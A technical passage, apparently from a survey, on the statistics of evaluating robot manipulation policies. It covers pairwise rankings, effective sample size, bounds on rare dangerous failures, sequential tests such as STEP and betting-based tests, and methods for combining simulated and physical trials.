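On the new tasks, counting completed steps instead of full successes raised the last figure to 4 of 5. Two policies may not be equally good even if the table shows no difference between them. With 50 trials each and success rates near 50%, even a simple test needs a gap of about 20 percentage points to detect a difference. The study used a sequential test, which allows checking the results after every trial, and adjusted it for multiple comparisons.

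According to the paper, many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they study small effects with even smaller samples. The paper also notes that its own intervals cover only the policies the team tested, and that training the same kind of policy again on the same data would produce a slightly different one. Showing that one training method beats another therefore requires several trained policies from each method, which multiplies the work.

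Even 1,800 trials are too few to estimate rare failure rates precisely. If no one had been injured in any of them, the upper bound on the injury rate would have been about 1 in 600 for that mixture of policies and tasks. For one policy on one task under one condition, the bound would have been 5.8%.

### Comparisons at seven universities

Careful standardization limits a test to a few tabletop setups. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) instead let evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks, though all of them used the same type of robot arm.

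For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from closely matched initial conditions. They then score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, state which one did better, and explain why. Conditions need to match only within a pair, so a difference in lighting between laboratories does little harm.

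To turn these preferences into a ranking, a standard method called the Bradley–Terry model gives each policy an ability score θ and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

The model then finds the scores that best fit the recorded preferences. Atreya and colleagues add terms for task difficulty and for how well each policy suits different kinds of task. Without these terms, a comparison on a task neither policy can do would count as much as an informative one.

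To check its ranking, RoboArena had evaluators run all seven policies on the task from each of 612 comparisons, 4,284 trials in total. Its pairwise ranking agreed with these full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, the check somewhat favored RoboArena, because the full results came from the same scenes and tasks as its own comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones.

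The main objection is that a ranking doesn't give an absolute success rate. In the formula above, adding 10 to every policy's score changes none of the probabilities. Two policies could split their comparisons evenly whether they both always succeed or both always fail. The average progress scores give some idea of absolute performance, but only for the tasks evaluators happened to choose.

A ranking is even less informative about danger. Suppose one of the seven policies drops a hot pan once in 1,000 trials. It would take part in about 175 of the 612 comparisons and have a 16% chance of dropping a pan at least once, and a single drop would probably make it lose one comparison. RoboArena screens new policies for unsafe behaviour before sending them to other laboratories, with a trained evaluator ready to intervene. This screening protects the robots from frequent trouble but doesn't measure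 how often a policy does something dangerous.

RoboArena covers a much wider range of scenes, while the Toyota study repeats the same conditions, which makes it easier to find out why two policies differ. Yakefu and colleagues describe a similar choice between stability, where one policy gets the same success rate each time, and fairness, where the ranking of several policies stays the same. Alternating between policies during testing can preserve their ranking even while every success rate drifts.

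### Fifty trials that carry the information of nine

Each repeat of an initial condition adds less information than a trial from a new one, because trials from the same condition tend to have the same outcome. A standard formula gives the size of this reduction.

Suppose n trials are divided into groups of m, and all trials in a group start from the same initial condition. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two trials from the same group. A ρ of 0 means the initial condition makes no difference to the outcome, and a ρ of 1 means all trials in a group have the same outcome.

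A single trial has variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The number of successes in a group of m trials has a variance made up of m such terms, plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρ × p(1 − p) each. Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed success rate:

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last factor is the design effect, which *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size:

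n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test runs ten trials from each of five initial conditions, and outcomes from the same condition have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 50 trials therefore give about as much information as nine independent ones. At a success rate of 80%, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 13.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for 50 independent trials.

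The table shows the effective sample size for different ways of using 50 trials.

| Initial conditions × trials from each | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 × 2 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| 10 × 5 | 27.8 | 16.7 |
| 5 × 10 | 17.9 | 9.1 |
| 1 × 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for robots. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that succeeded 86% of the time but had 95% of its failures in a quarter of the initial conditions. It must have failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and about 1% of the time elsewhere, which implies a correlation of at least 0.4 between two trials from the same condition. In the lighting experiment, outcomes for the same policy and object placement matched in 29 of 40 cases, compared with 23.6 expected by chance. This suggests a correlation of about 0.3, although 40 cases are too few for a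 good estimate.

Repeating trials from the same initial conditions soon adds little information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on human ratings of AI systems, derives that the effective sample size of a single group can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation within the group. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of trials from one initial condition counts as at most two independent trials. With five conditions the limit is ten, so going from 50 trials to 1,000 would raise the effective sample size only from 9.1 to 9.95.

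The same formula applies to trials that share a week, a robot or an evaluator, and even a tiny correlation can matter if the groups are large. In the earlier example of weekly drift, two trials from the same week have a correlation of only about 0.016. If the 33,000 trials at Google had come in ten groups with that correlation, they would have given about as much information about the long-run success rate as 630 independent trials. Trials from a single robot can't be used to estimate how much robots differ. *ArmnetBench* ran each task on only one station, so it doesn't show whether another station would give the same results.

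### Bounds on rare failures when conditions repeat

With the effective sample size of 9.1 in place of 50, the upper bound after a test without failures rises from 5.8% to 28%.

The 28% is only a rough guide, because an effective sample size reproduces the variance but can't simply replace n in a guarantee, as Noonan (2026) points out for a related problem in *The Exceedance Design Effect*. With no failures, the correct bound depends on how the failure rate varies between initial conditions. If the rate follows a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 19%. If the policy never fails in some conditions and fails at the same rate in all the others, the bound is about 29%. Both are more than three times the bound for independent trials.

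Nobody can estimate the correlation between repeats of the same arrangement from a test without failures, because all the outcomes are the same. Using the correlation for ordinary task success instead is risky. In an experiment with scored documents, Noonan found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. The correlation for dangerous failures could be lower or higher than for ordinary task success. A motor that cuts out at random would have almost the same chance of failing in every arrangement, so repeats would be nearly as informative as independent trials. If a robot instead drops the pan whenever the handle points away from it, the correlation would be near 1, and repeating the other arrangements would add almost no information.

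A more cautious method is to count initial conditions instead of trials. If evaluators choose five conditions at random and see no failure in any of them, then at 95% confidence at most 45% of conditions would produce a failure in a test of that length. The failure rate per trial can't be higher than that share, so it is also at most 45%. This bound requires no estimate of the correlation, but it is very loose with only five conditions.

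*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for factory robots, similarly recommends treating a continuous run, in which each job starts from the state the previous job left, as one observation or accounting for the dependence between jobs. It also warns that methods for estimating this dependence can be unreliable when there are few runs.

The figure of about 219,000 trials for the home robot that should cause at most one dangerous failure in 73,000 tasks holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose a company built 100 kitchen arrangements, chosen at random from real homes, and ran 2,190 trials in each without a dangerous failure. If each arrangement counted as a single trial, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3%, more than 2,000 times the target. The true rate might be far lower, but showing that would require many more arrangements or a good reason to believe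 that the arrangement doesn't affect the failure rate.

Reusing conditions makes sense for comparing policies. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, uses the same configurations for every policy so that none gets an easier set. Toyota's protocol also gives every policy the same 50 initial conditions, but runs each policy only once from each. Careful resets take extra time, however.

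## Tests that compare two policies and may stop early

If two policies run the same number of trials, the difference between their observed success rates varies by chance about 1.4 times as much as either rate alone. Comparing two policies therefore takes more trials than measuring one of them to the same precision. Evaluators can save some trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but ordinary statistical tests do not account for early stopping.

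### Choosing the number of trials in advance

Suppose an engineer hopes that a change has raised a policy's success rate from 60% to 70%. The engineer accepts a 5% false positive rate, split equally between the two directions, and wants 80% power. By the normal approximation, the number of trials for each policy is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p̄ is their average. This gives 356 trials per policy, or 712 in all. At two and a half minutes per trial, they take about 30 hours.

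The first term in the brackets sets the threshold for declaring a difference. With 356 trials each, two equally good policies would show a difference of more than 7.0 percentage points only 5% of the time. The second term sets the power. If the true difference is 10 points, the observed difference has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points and exceeds 7.0 points 80% of the time. With only 50 trials per policy, the power drops to about 18%.

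| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

The engineer has to pick a row of this table before knowing the true gap. A test planned for a 10-point gap wastes hundreds of trials if the true gap is 30 points, and will probably be inconclusive if it is 5. The engineer may be tempted to run 20 trials, look at the results, and continue only if they are unclear.

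### Why an ordinary test can't be checked repeatedly

When two policies are equally good, the gap between their observed success rates still fluctuates as results come in. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if it is run once, at a time chosen in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance well above 5%.

For normally distributed data, two evenly spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%, five raise it to 14%, and ten to 19%. An evaluator who checks after every 10 trials, up to 50, therefore has roughly a one in seven chance of finding a difference that does not exist. An evaluator who kept adding trials and checking without limit would be certain to find one eventually.

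*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* shows in simulation that applying Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, after every trial pushes the false positive rate above the 5% limit. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of checks, so fifty checks would each use a level of 0.1%. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because consecutive checks share nearly all their data and so tend to produce the same false positives. In the paper's simulations, the corrected test had much less power than methods designed for repeated checking.

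### STEP: working out the stopping rule beforehand

The paper's own method, STEP, avoids that waste by calculating exactly how likely each sequence of results would be if the new policy were no better. The evaluator chooses a false positive rate and a maximum number of trials per policy, for example 5% and 50. A computer then works out the complete stopping rule before the trials begin.

After each pair of trials, one from each policy, STEP uses only the old policy's successes, the new policy's successes, and the number of trials so far, so the order of the results does not matter. After 10 pairs there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations, which the paper calls states, and the rule specifies whether to stop or continue in each one.

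STEP releases the permitted false positive risk gradually. With a 5% limit and a maximum of 50 trials, each trial adds 0.1 percentage points, so the chance of a false positive is at most 1% by trial 10 and 2% by trial 20. Any unused risk remains available for later trials.

The calculation must hold for every pair of success rates at which the new policy is no better. The worst cases are equal rates, so STEP checks about 100 equal pairs between 0% and 100%. For each pair, it calculates the probability of reaching every state without having stopped earlier.

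It then chooses as many stopping states as the risk budget allows. For each state s, let w(s) be the probability of stopping there and declaring the new policy better. At trial n, with a false positive limit α and a maximum of N trials, the computer solves this problem:

maximise Σ w(s), with each w(s) between 0 and 1,

subject to R + Σ P(s) × w(s) ≤ n × α/N for every equal pair of success rates

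Here P(s) is the probability of reaching state s without having stopped, and R is the false positive risk from earlier trials. Both depend on the pair of success rates being checked. This optimization problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The solution favours stopping in states that rarely occur when the policies are equal, because stopping there uses little of the budget.

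For example, suppose the new policy succeeds in its first four trials and the old one fails in all four. If both had a 50% success rate, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, or 0.39%. The budget by trial four is 0.4%, so a rule that had used none of it earlier could stop here. The same results would be even less likely if both policies had a success rate of 10%, or both had 90%.

A mirror-image rule tests whether the old policy is better. STEP applies the 5% limit to each direction separately, whereas the calculation that gave 356 trials split it between the two directions. With STEP's convention, a fixed-size test would need 281 trials per policy to distinguish 60% from 70%, so a fair estimate of how many trials STEP saves should use 281 as the baseline.

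### What STEP saved on real robots

In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel. A policy trained for 10,000 steps succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and the same policy trained for 80,000 steps succeeded in 92%. When the team applied STEP to the recorded results, it reached a decision after 19 trials per policy with a maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500. The team concludes that a generous maximum adds few trials, but in 400 simulated repeats with the same success rates, the larger maximum noticeably raised the average, from 19 trials to 28.

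The towel trials also used only five initial conditions, with ten repeats of each, so they are much weaker evidence about other arrangements.

STEP did not resolve closer comparisons. In a toy kitchen, a robot put a carrot on a plate, sometimes with other objects nearby as distractors. One policy succeeded in 68% of 100 trials when distractors appeared a fifth of the time, and in 59% when they appeared two-fifths of the time. With 100 trials, there was little chance of detecting a 9-point drop, so STEP's failure to separate the two rates does not show that the distractors were harmless. If the true rates were 59% and 68%, even an idealised sequential test designed for those rates would need a maximum of about 500 trials for 80% power, while a fixed-size test would need about 353. A sequential test often stops sooner, but it needs a larger maximum to have the same power.

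STEP did relatively well when success rates were near 0%. In a simulated block-stacking task, one policy never succeeded and another succeeded 3% of the time. With a false positive limit of 1%, STEP distinguished them after 225 trials each, while two other sequential tests took 329 and 417. A policy with a 3% success rate should have about seven successes by trial 225. If the policies were equally good, each success would be equally likely to come from either one, and the chance of all seven coming from the better-looking policy would be 1 in 128, or 0.8%. The hundreds of trials in which both policies fail add very little evidence.

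### Tests as bets

Unlike STEP, an anytime-valid test doesn't need a maximum number of trials, so an evaluator can check it after every trial for as long as the budget lasts. Such a test is easiest to understand as a series of bets that the new policy is better.

The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each pair of trials, they choose a fraction ξ (the Greek letter xi) of the stake to bet, between 0 and 1. If the old policy scores r₀ and the new one scores r₁, the stake changes by the rule

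new stake = old stake × (1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀))

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the evaluator always bets half the current stake. The stake grows by a factor of 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. The evaluator declares the new policy better when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, which takes eight wins without a loss, or ten wins with one loss.

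The threshold of 20 limits the false positive rate to 5%. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the average stake over many repeats of the experiment cannot rise above 1. If more than one repeat in 20 reached a stake of 20 and stopped there, those repeats alone would bring the average above 1. So at most 5% of repeats can ever reach the threshold, however often the evaluator checks, a result called Ville's inequality.

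The size of the bet affects how long the test takes but not this guarantee, as long as the evaluator chooses it before seeing the next result. Suppose the true success rates are 60% for the old policy and 70% for the new one. The new policy alone then succeeds in 28% of pairs, and the old policy alone in 18%. Betting half the stake each time would shrink the stake in the long run, even though the new policy is better, because one win and one loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The best constant bet is about 22% of the stake, and a typical test then takes roughly 270 pairs, although individual tests vary widely.

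A test with a 5% false positive rate declares an improvement in 5% of comparisons where there is none, but the share of its declared improvements that are false can be much higher. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes, of which 10 are real improvements, with 80% power. On average, it will detect eight of the ten and wrongly declare 4.5 of the other 90 to be improvements, so more than a third of its declared improvements will be false. The main theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder et al., 2026) is worded as a limit on this share, but its proof limits the false positive rate.

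### Counting partial success

The betting rule works for any score between 0 and 1, so it can use more information than success or failure. A policy that always fails after seven of eight steps is probably better than one that never moves, but both have a success rate of zero. Snyder and colleagues use such scores in N-SCORE, which adjusts the bet after each pair of trials based on the scores so far.

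They applied it to data from the Toyota study, in which evaluators had divided each task into equally weighted steps. The table compares the total number of trials across five simulated tasks and five physical ones. If a test reached no decision on a task, the total includes every trial available for that task.

| Method | Simulated trials | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | 2,000 | 500 |
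| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

The partial-credit test used 70% fewer simulated trials and 43% fewer physical trials than the fixed-size test. On the apple-cutting task, it reached a decision after 29 physical trials per policy, while STEP had not reached one after 50. These percentages depend on how many trials were originally planned. If the Toyota team had planned 30 physical trials per policy instead of 50, the test would have saved fewer of them.

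Most of the extra saving comes from the partial-credit scores. When trials were scored only as successes or failures, N-SCORE needed roughly a quarter more trials than STEP, with an average of about 118 per policy compared with 95 across 35 simulated pairs of success rates. N-SCORE needs more because it allows unlimited checking, which means reserving some of the permitted error for trials that will never be run.

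A test that uses partial credit compares average scores rather than success rates, so it can favour a policy that usually gets further through the task but finishes less often. Evaluators need to set the steps and their weights before testing, because choosing them afterwards could favour the policy they prefer.

Both methods assume that each pair of trials is drawn independently of the other pairs and from the same conditions. Snyder and colleagues warn that running both policies from the same initial condition, as RoboArena's evaluators do, could raise the false positive rate if the policies tend to fail in different conditions. This concern applies to STEP, which treats the two results in a pair as independent, but it seems too cautious for the betting rule. The average of r₁ − r₀ is the difference between the policies' average scores even if their results are correlated, so the bets remain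 unfavourable when the new policy is no better.

### Ranking many policies

Ranking seven policies requires 21 pairwise comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 66%. The Bonferroni correction limits this overall chance to 5% by allowing each comparison only a 0.24% chance. In the betting version, each stake would have to reach 420 instead of 20. Because a successful stake grows exponentially, this takes only about twice as many trials, but doubling a robot experiment is still expensive.

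*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) lowers the required stake by reusing the permitted error from comparisons that have been decided. Suppose three policies require three comparisons with a total error limit of 5%. Each comparison starts with a third of that, 1.67%, so its stake must reach 60. Once one comparison is decided, its share is split between the other two, and their threshold falls to 40. The last comparison gets the full 5%, so its threshold is 20.

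Recycling the permitted error is safe because the guarantee limits the chance of making any error in the ranking, not the number of errors. A correct first decision uses none of the permitted error, and if the first decision is wrong, the ranking already contains an error, so later mistakes don't count again.

AnyRank also chooses which policy to run next, so it runs fewer trials on policies whose comparisons are already settled. It can use a predicted ranking, for example from simulation, to divide the permitted error at the start. A bad prediction makes the test slower but does not invalidate it, and even a good one may help only a little. On a towel-folding task, predictions that correlated strongly with real performance reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

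In one of its best results, AnyRank fully ranked four RoboArena policies in about half as many trials as the Bonferroni method. In tests on artificial data, with a maximum of 5,000 trials per policy, it used 8% fewer trials for five policies and 37% fewer for ten. But it often leaves policies unranked. With all the available data on seven RoboArena policies, it could not separate three that had nearly equal scores.

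The Bradley–Terry model that RoboArena uses always gives a complete ranking, but it ranks policies by how often they win, not by their average score. Badithela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a steady policy that always scores 0.8 or 0.9 and a risky one that completes the task in 70% of trials and scores zero in the other 30%. The steady policy averages 0.85 and the risky one 0.70, but the risky one wins 70% of their direct comparisons. The model therefore ranks the risky policy first, even if a score of zero means a broken plate.

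AnyRank also assumes stable conditions. Badithela and colleagues checked the physical data for all 34 policies in their paper and found no significant sign of drift in any. But a slow change like the one Google found over five months can easily go undetected in small samples.

### Telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000

Suppose an old policy has a dangerous failure once in 1,000 trials and a new one once in 10,000. That is a major safety improvement, but the success rates, 99.9% and 99.99%, differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A fixed-size test needs about 10,650 trials per policy to distinguish the policies, according to the standard formula based on the normal approximation. The approximation is less reliable for such rare events, but an exact test with that many trials has about 79% power, so the figure is close enough.

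The table shows what happens as failures become rarer while the two policies' failure rates stay a factor of ten apart. The hours are based on two and a half minutes per trial.

| Failure rates | Trials per policy | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | 100 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 1,059 | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 10,652 | 888 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 106,582 | 8,882 |

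Stopping early reduces these numbers, but they stay in the thousands. In one-sided tests at the 5% level, a fixed-size test would need about 8,400 trials per policy to distinguish failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a betting test with the best constant bet would typically need about 7,000. The 70% reduction from the partial-credit experiments is unlikely to carry over, but even if it did, the original 10,650 trials per policy would fall only to about 3,200.

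As in the block-stacking task, the evidence comes almost entirely from the rare events. If the policies were equally dangerous, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one. The chance that four failures all came from the old policy would be 1 in 16 (6.3%), which is too high to be significant at the 5% level. For five failures it would be 1 in 32 (3.1%). The test therefore needs at least five dangerous failures from the old policy, such as five dropped hot pans, and these take about 5,000 trials on average.

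Early stopping is more useful when the new policy is much worse than expected. If the new policy drops a pan in one trial out of 20 and the old policy almost never does, five drops will occur within about 100 trials, and a sequential test can end the experiment there instead of running the thousands of trials planned. A sensible evaluator would probably stop after the first or second drop, without waiting for statistical significance.

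A comparison also can't show that the better policy is safe enough, which still requires a bound on its own failure rate.

### Do partial-credit scores measure danger?

Partial credit speeds up a comparison because every trial adds information. A similar score for safety would be very valuable, since most trials contain no dangerous failure. However, the scores in the Toyota data measure progress through a task, so a robot that completes seven of eight steps and then burns someone scores 0.875, while one that stops safely after two steps scores 0.25.

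Success criteria can also mix constraint violations with task completion. In the carrot experiment, a trial counted as a failure if the robot hit the back wall, pushed the plate into the sink, knocked the carrot off the counter or pressed down too far on the table. A trial in which the robot hit the wall therefore got the same score as one in which the carrot never reached the plate. Gao and colleagues list constraint violations separately from task completion among the things an evaluation should test.

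An evaluator could score danger directly, for instance by measuring the greatest force the robot exerts in each trial. N-SCORE would work with this measure if the force had a known upper limit. But the test compares averages, and a policy with a low average can still exert extreme force in a few trials.

Suppose one policy always presses with 10 newtons, while a second presses with 5 newtons in 999 trials out of 1,000 and with 500 newtons in the other. The second has a lower average force, about 5.5 newtons, but only it could crush a hand. A betting test on a scale from 0 to 500 newtons could end after about 300 trials of each policy with the result that the second is gentler on average. In roughly three-quarters of such tests, the 500-newton press would not yet have happened.

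Scores of this kind are more informative when mild and severe events have the same cause. If a robot spills hot soup because it carries the bowl at an angle, the angle in ordinary trials probably helps predict the risk of a spill. The angle may not help if the robot spills the soup because its camera occasionally freezes. Evaluators would need evidence that the mild and severe events are connected before relying on the score, and that evidence is hard to get when severe failures are rare.

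## Adding simulated trials to physical ones

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without anyone resetting the scene, but the success rate it gives may be wrong. Running some of the same trials on the physical robot gives an estimate of the error. The evaluator can then correct the simulated success rate, and the corrected figure is sometimes more precise than an estimate from the physical trials alone.

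### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that combines simulated and physical trials. The evaluator draws many initial conditions at random and runs the policy from all of them in simulation. For a small random subset, the evaluator also recreates the condition on a real table and runs the policy on the robot. Each condition in the subset gives a paired trial, with one physical score and one simulated score.

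The underlying technique is prediction-powered inference. Statisticians have used it for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a limited number of images and a computer vision model labels the rest.

Suppose there are n paired trials and N further trials in simulation only. Write Y for a physical score and f for a simulated one. The estimate of the true success rate is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f + (1/n) × Σ (Y − f)

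where the first sum covers the simulation-only trials and the second covers the pairs. If the simulator is six points too generous on average, the first term is six points too high and the second subtracts six points. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that both groups of trials come from the same range of conditions.

A bad simulator does make the estimate less precise. The two groups of trials are independent, so their variances add:

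variance = σ_f²/N + σ_D²/n, with σ_D² = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

Here σ_Y², σ_f² and σ_D² are the variances of the physical scores, the simulated scores and the differences between them, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair. Physical trials alone have a variance of σ_Y²/n. The combined estimate beats them when

ρ > (σ_f / 2σ_Y) × (1 + n/N)

If physical and simulated scores vary equally and simulated trials are plentiful, the correlation has to exceed about 0.5.

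### Fifty pairs and 1,000 simulated trials

Suppose 50 paired trials give these counts:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical success | 39 | 1 |
| Physical failure | 4 | 6 |

In the paired trials, the policy succeeded 80% of the time on the robot and 86% of the time in simulation, so the correction is −6 points. If the policy succeeds in 870 of 1,000 further simulated trials, the combined estimate is 87% − 6 points = 81%.

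The differences have a variance of 0.096, compared with 0.16 for the physical scores. The standard deviation of the combined estimate is 4.5 percentage points, while 50 physical trials alone give 5.7. Matching 4.5 points without the simulator would take about 78 physical trials. Even with a million simulated trials, the combined estimate would be only as precise as one from 83 physical trials, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

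If the robot and the simulator disagreed in nine pairs instead of five, with the same totals of 40 and 43 successes, the estimate would still be 81%, but its standard deviation would be 6.0 points, larger than without the simulator. The overall success rates are 80% and 86% in both cases, so the paired results are needed to tell whether the simulator is useful.

### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added about 2,100 objects from an existing library to the simulation. To make the pairs agree better, they used the same random seed for the physical and simulated runs and averaged each simulated score over 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square.

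The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on the other objects. The second, a general-purpose policy called π0, had extra training on seven objects. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Each experiment used 60 paired evaluations.

| Policy | Average physical score | Correlation | Variance of physical scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
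|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four object positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Based on the variances alone, the savings in the first two rows could have been as high as 48% and 35%. Part of the shortfall probably arises because SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for small samples and assume nothing about the scores except their range.

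Reducing physical trials by a quarter may not save enough time to justify building the simulation. For the tomato policy, SureSim narrowed the interval by 14%, so 60 evaluations gave about the same precision as 82 without simulation. Each evaluation was an average of five physical trials, so the method saved roughly 110 trials, or four and a half hours at two and a half minutes each. Modelling 120 objects, scanning the background and calibrating the cameras could easily take longer, although a laboratory can reuse the simulation for other policies.

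The extra objects may also bias the estimate. In the second experiment, π0 averaged 0.82 on simulated copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the library objects. If the library objects are harder, the estimate for the real objects will be about five points too low, and the pairs cannot correct this because they contain no library objects.

In *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain from the same estimator. They had a robot grasp an E-shaped block. They made three separate estimates for each policy, each from 20 pairs and 1,000 simulated trials, and ran 300 physical trials as a reference. For one policy, whose reference was 65%, the 20 physical trials alone gave 75%, 55% and 75%, while the combined estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%.

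However, the paired results don't support such a large gain. The robot and the simulator had different outcomes in 19 of this policy's 60 pairs, so the variance of the differences was 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the physical scores. By the formula above, the combined estimates should vary more than the physical ones, with a standard deviation of about 12 points rather than the reported 2.6. The second policy has the same problem to a smaller degree. Three estimates per policy are too few to outweigh the paired results, and the narrow spread may be luck.

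### Giving the simulator less weight

An evaluator can reduce the effect of a poor simulator by multiplying the simulated scores by a weight between 0 and 1. With the best weight and unlimited simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is (1 − ρ²) times that of physical trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and physical scores. In theory, then, adding the simulator never increases the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

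Statisticians call this technique control variates. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied it to a driving simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, whose measurements had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones. For a closest-distance measure at intersections, 138 paired scenes and 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real scenes. Reconstructing a recorded drive is an unusually favourable case, and few robot simulators come close to that correlation.

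The evaluator also doesn't know the best weight in advance. Estimating both the weight and the resulting variance from the same few pairs can make the interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues found in simulation that intervals from this technique could become less reliable as they added simulated trials, so SureSim uses a more conservative method.

### Video models as simulators

A physics simulator needs a 3D model of every object. A learned video simulator instead uses a neural network trained on recordings of robots. The network takes the current camera image and the robot's next movement, and predicts the next image. The policy uses that image to choose another movement, and this repeats until a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded.

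Several teams have compared these simulators with physical robots, and the two usually rank policies similarly. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) covers eight policies, five tasks and more than 1,600 physical trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced the RoboArena ranking of eight policies in 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

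Other video simulators overestimate how well policies perform. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) ran policies from 20 matched starting configurations for each of four tasks. Simulated and physical scores were strongly correlated across policies, but the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high in three of the tasks. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that both video models it tested made tasks easier. Because the bias can go in either direction, correcting for it requires physical trials.

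The correlation between simulated and physical success rates across policies does not measure this bias. If three policies succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of physical trials, and a simulator predicts 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is 40 percentage points too low. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) therefore reports errors in ranking and errors in success rate separately.

A simulator can rank policies well and still misestimate their success rates. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points in their success rates. A comparison model also had a high rank correlation, 0.90, but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. The policies' success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, which makes them fairly easy to rank. The reference success rates also came from a physics simulator, so the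 result shows how well one simulator imitates another.

*BWM* (2026) used the same kind of reference and reported correlations from 0.48 to 0.99 for six video simulators on the same five policies. A good result for one video simulator is therefore weak evidence about another. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may still misrank a new policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

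An estimator like SureSim depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcome of each trial, so agreement across policies is the wrong measure. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of physical trials and 70% of simulated ones, but its successes in the two settings are unrelated. Although the simulator's average is correct, the differences between paired physical and simulated scores have twice the variance of the physical scores, so adding the simulated trials makes the estimate less precise.

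*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) provides the kind of paired data needed to check this. It compares six RoboArena policies over 90 matched sessions each and reports a correlation of 0.983 between their real success rates and those predicted by a video model. This correlation is calculated from six averages, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the 540 individual outcomes. The model was also given the policies' recorded movements, and the policies did not respond to the images it generated. The test therefore shows that the model can predict the result of given movements, but not that it could replace the physical trials.

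### Choosing the next physical trial

SureSim picks its physical trials at random. An evaluator who wants to find out where a policy works and where it doesn't can often learn more by choosing each trial based on the earlier results.

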